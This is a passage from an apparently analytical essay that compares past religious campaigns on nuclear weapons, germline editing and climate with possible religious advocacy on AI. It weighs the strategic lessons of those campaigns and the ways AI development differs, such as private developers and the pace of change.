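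| Evangelical Climate Initiative | A law to cut emissions | Weak | Brief | Congress, which was divided | No law |
| *Laudato Si'* | Many changes, including less use of fossil fuels | Weak in the United States | Little | Many governments | Little measurable change in opinion |

A specific demand helps supporters tell whether they have won, but the germline resolution was very specific and still failed. The 1980 letter asked for less and got most of it within three months. Carter could easily grant an inquiry, whereas a ban would have required Congress to overrule scientists who expected great medical benefits. Moore and Rodriguez's request to Trump for an advisory council was similarly easy to grant, but they did not get one, so a modest demand does not guarantee success either.

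Lay organisation matters most when a demand has powerful opponents. In Georgia, an interfaith group led by Alexis Chase, an Episcopal priest, checked the energy use of Southern Baptist churches and taught their members to save money at home. At the end of the class, the organisers gave people a number to call about three planned coal plants. Lay leaders from five churches called their electricity cooperative, and Bean and Teles report that this helped get two of the plants cancelled. The freeze movement was thousands of times larger but did not stop any missiles. Chase's group had chosen a decision that local people could influence as customers, since a cooperative is more directly accountable to its customers than a president is to marchers.

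The climate fight suggests that religious campaigns need support across parties, but that support may not be enough. The signers of the germline resolution came from almost the whole political range and still got no law. Even when broad agreement among clergy shows that a demand offends few believers, those believers may not punish a politician who ignores it. Party positions can also change. Tony Perkins, who signed the 2007 letter against Cizik, broke with business conservatives in 2025 to oppose a federal override of state AI laws. Republicans have not yet agreed on AI as they had on carbon, which gives religious campaigners an opening that Cizik lacked.

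The greatest advantage of the people who wrote to Carter was probably that they had an institution able to act. The ban treaty's supporters also had one, a UN conference that could write international law, but it could not make the nuclear powers attend. Religious campaigners on AI therefore need to ask both whether an institution will listen and whether it has authority over the companies or governments that would have to stop.

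### How AI differs

Governments own all the world's nuclear weapons, so campaigners know whom to address. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and a government can slow them only by regulating firms that bring it tax revenue and an advantage over rivals. The climate campaigners faced a similar problem with energy companies. Unlike missile commanders, AI companies have customers, employees and investors who can put pressure on them directly. But the religious leaders of 1980 doubted that companies would restrain themselves and so wanted public regulation. They would probably have thought the Rome Call relied too much on companies' goodwill.

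AI also changes faster than churches usually work. The American bishops began their letter on nuclear weapons in 1980 and published it in 1983, and they could be confident that warheads would raise much the same moral questions at the end as at the start. A letter on AI begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and written over the same length of time, would have appeared after companies had moved from chatbots to agents that act by themselves. Church leaders can partly avoid this problem by stating a lasting principle, such as human control, and leaving experts to apply it, but the result is vague, as with the Rome Call. Local organisers cannot avoid the problem this way, because congregations need years to learn a subject and trust the people who teach it.

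Nuclear campaigners could also point to Hiroshima. *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (Caccia, 2025) opens its case to the ban treaty's members with the suffering of the victims of the US atomic bombings. People who warn about loss of control over AI can cite alarming tests and incidents, but no disaster on that scale. Climate campaigners had a milder version of this difficulty. Peter Illyn, a pastor who worked on both climate and endangered species, told Bean and Teles that endangered species were easier to talk about because people could see them. On climate, opponents could get a busy pastor to choose another subject just by starting an argument, even if they didn't win it.

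The biologists' moratorium of 1974 is the best evidence that people can hold back a technology before it has killed anyone. It worked partly because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their researchers relied on public grants and had little to sell. Today's AI developers are also few, and some have called for slower development, but they are competing for customers and have raised enormous sums from investors who expect them to win.
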